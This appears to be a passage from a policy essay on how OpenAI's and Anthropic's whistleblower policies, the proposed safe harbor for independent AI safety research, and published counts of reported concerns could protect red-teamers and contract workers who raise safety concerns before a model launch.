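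OpenAI's 2026 policy is much more useful to a tester who wants to delay a launch. It covers "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which arguably includes an unpaid volunteer like Labenz. OpenAI lists "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" among its examples of safety concerns, so a red-teamer could complain that the company had cut a test short. Most whistleblower statutes would not clearly cover that complaint.

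OpenAI's Compliance team receives the concern and consults experts. It checks whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. It may then send the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that people could report to a board member, but the channels listed in the policy do not include the board. A tester in Labenz's position who used those channels would have to persuade Compliance before the concern could reach the board.

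Compliance also doesn't have to decide whether the objection is right. It can conclude that the right people have already considered the risk and accepted it, and it promises only to tell the tester when the review is over. For ordinary misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such times for safety concerns, although a launch date makes them urgent.

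The policy is less clear for a vendor's staff. Under a footnote, they should take concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The footnote is in the section on misconduct, but a worker in a hurry could read it as a general rule. The vendor might then have to decide whether to risk annoying its customer by complaining about the customer's product.

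OpenAI also accepts anonymous reports through its Integrity Line, which it opened in April 2024, according to the page that introduces its *Raising Concerns Policy*. That was well after Labenz lost his access. Anonymity protects a red-teamer less well than it protects an employee in a large department. OpenAI asks red-teamers to log their prompts, so a report about an unusual attack may point to the only person who tried it.

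The policy would protect some of what Labenz did, but not all. It forbids any adverse action against someone for raising a concern in good faith, which would seem to include removing them from a red team. But it also classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so a red-teamer who safely sent a warning to Compliance could still lose access for discussing the model with a friend. The policy also allows people to report to a government body or to Congress without telling OpenAI first. This permission is clearer than anything in the NDA excerpts OpenAI has published, and testers should keep a copy of the policy.

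A company's own policy may be weak protection in court. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it explicitly grants them and the person's contract does not disclaim them. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. These cases show that people who report internally can still face retaliation, but the figure overstates the risk because most people probably complain internally before they go anywhere else.

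Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, describes three reporting channels for employees, including an anonymous line for breaches of its safety commitments. For third parties, it lists a form for security vulnerabilities, rewards for finding flaws in its classifiers, and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. Outsiders can use any of these to report that a model did something bad. None is an obvious place to say that Anthropic should postpone a launch, though a tester could write that to the email address. If the internal policy does cover vendors and research collaborators, as the company told the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic should tell them how to use it.

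### The proposed safe harbor

People who test a model without an invitation run a different risk. Most big developers' terms of service forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards, so a company can suspend the account of a researcher who does this to find flaws, or even sue. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers published an open letter asking companies for two voluntary commitments, which they explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

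Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. In the United States, this would mainly concern the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a section of copyright law that restricts bypassing digital locks. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would promise not to close the researcher's account. A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker during a test, so it might approve some researchers beforehand or review suspensions afterwards. The proposal's supporters would like independent third parties to help with these approvals and reviews.

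OpenAI responded to an early draft of the letter by extending its existing protection to "academic model safety research". But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of the seven developers it examined offered comprehensive protection. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed the letter.

The safe harbor proposal covers models that are already public, so it does little for a red-teamer under an NDA. That person has permission to attack the model and doesn't need protection from an anti-hacking law. The more likely risks are a breach-of-contract claim and the loss of future work. After launch, the safe harbor would protect a tester who used an ordinary account to repeat the attack, but not one who made public a warning they had given the company before launch.

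The technical safe harbor could, however, work before launch in a slightly different form. A developer could promise not to end a tester's access, or refuse them later work, for taking a concern to a named board member or a government agency. In 2023, Labenz similarly suggested that governments establish that developers can't cut off red teams for reporting concerns. The developer could still remove a tester who described the model to friends, and would have a much better case for doing so once it had told every tester whom they could talk to.

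A promise of this kind would need to cover people who work through a vendor. Anthropic already requires suppliers to follow its vendor code of conduct, so it could also require them to pass on safety concerns within a day and to keep employing the people who raise them. Vendors would have little reason to resist if every large customer asked for the same thing.

### What published counts could show

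Outsiders can't tell whether any of these policies work for non-employees, because developers do not seem to publish the results. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI company employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy. A vendor's worker, who may never have been told which developer the work is for, presumably knows even less.

Each developer could publish a short table every year of the safety concerns raised by employees, individual red-teamers, evaluation organisations and vendors' workers. For each group, it would give the number of people, the number of concerns they raised and the typical time to a first answer. It would also give the number of concerns that reached the board's safety committee before a launch, and the number that led the company to change or delay a launch. None of this would reveal a trade secret, although a company might have to merge the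 smallest groups to protect people's identities.

A low count of reported concerns would be hard to interpret. Suppose one contract worker in a thousand comes across something serious in a year, which would make 50 concerns on platforms with 50,000 people. If the developer received only three, either the workers found much less than expected or most of those who found something told nobody who could act. A survey could distinguish between these explanations by asking a random sample of workers whether they had seen anything that worried them, whether they knew where to report it, and what happened if they reported it.

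A developer could also test the reporting route directly. It could pick a safeguard that is safe to disable, tell the workers how it normally behaves, and then switch it off on one platform. It could then count how many workers reported the change and measure how long the first report took to reach someone with authority over a launch. If reports got stuck at the vendor, the developer would know which part of the route to fix.

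Retaliation is harder to measure, because a company rarely has to explain why it didn't invite a freelancer back. It could compare the people who raised concerns with others who did similar work and had similar performance ratings, and publish how many in each group got another contract within six months. With only a dozen reports a year, only a very large difference would mean much, so several developers would need to pool their figures. Someone outside the companies should do the comparison, since a manager who dropped a red-teamer for raising concerns could also have lowered their performance rating.
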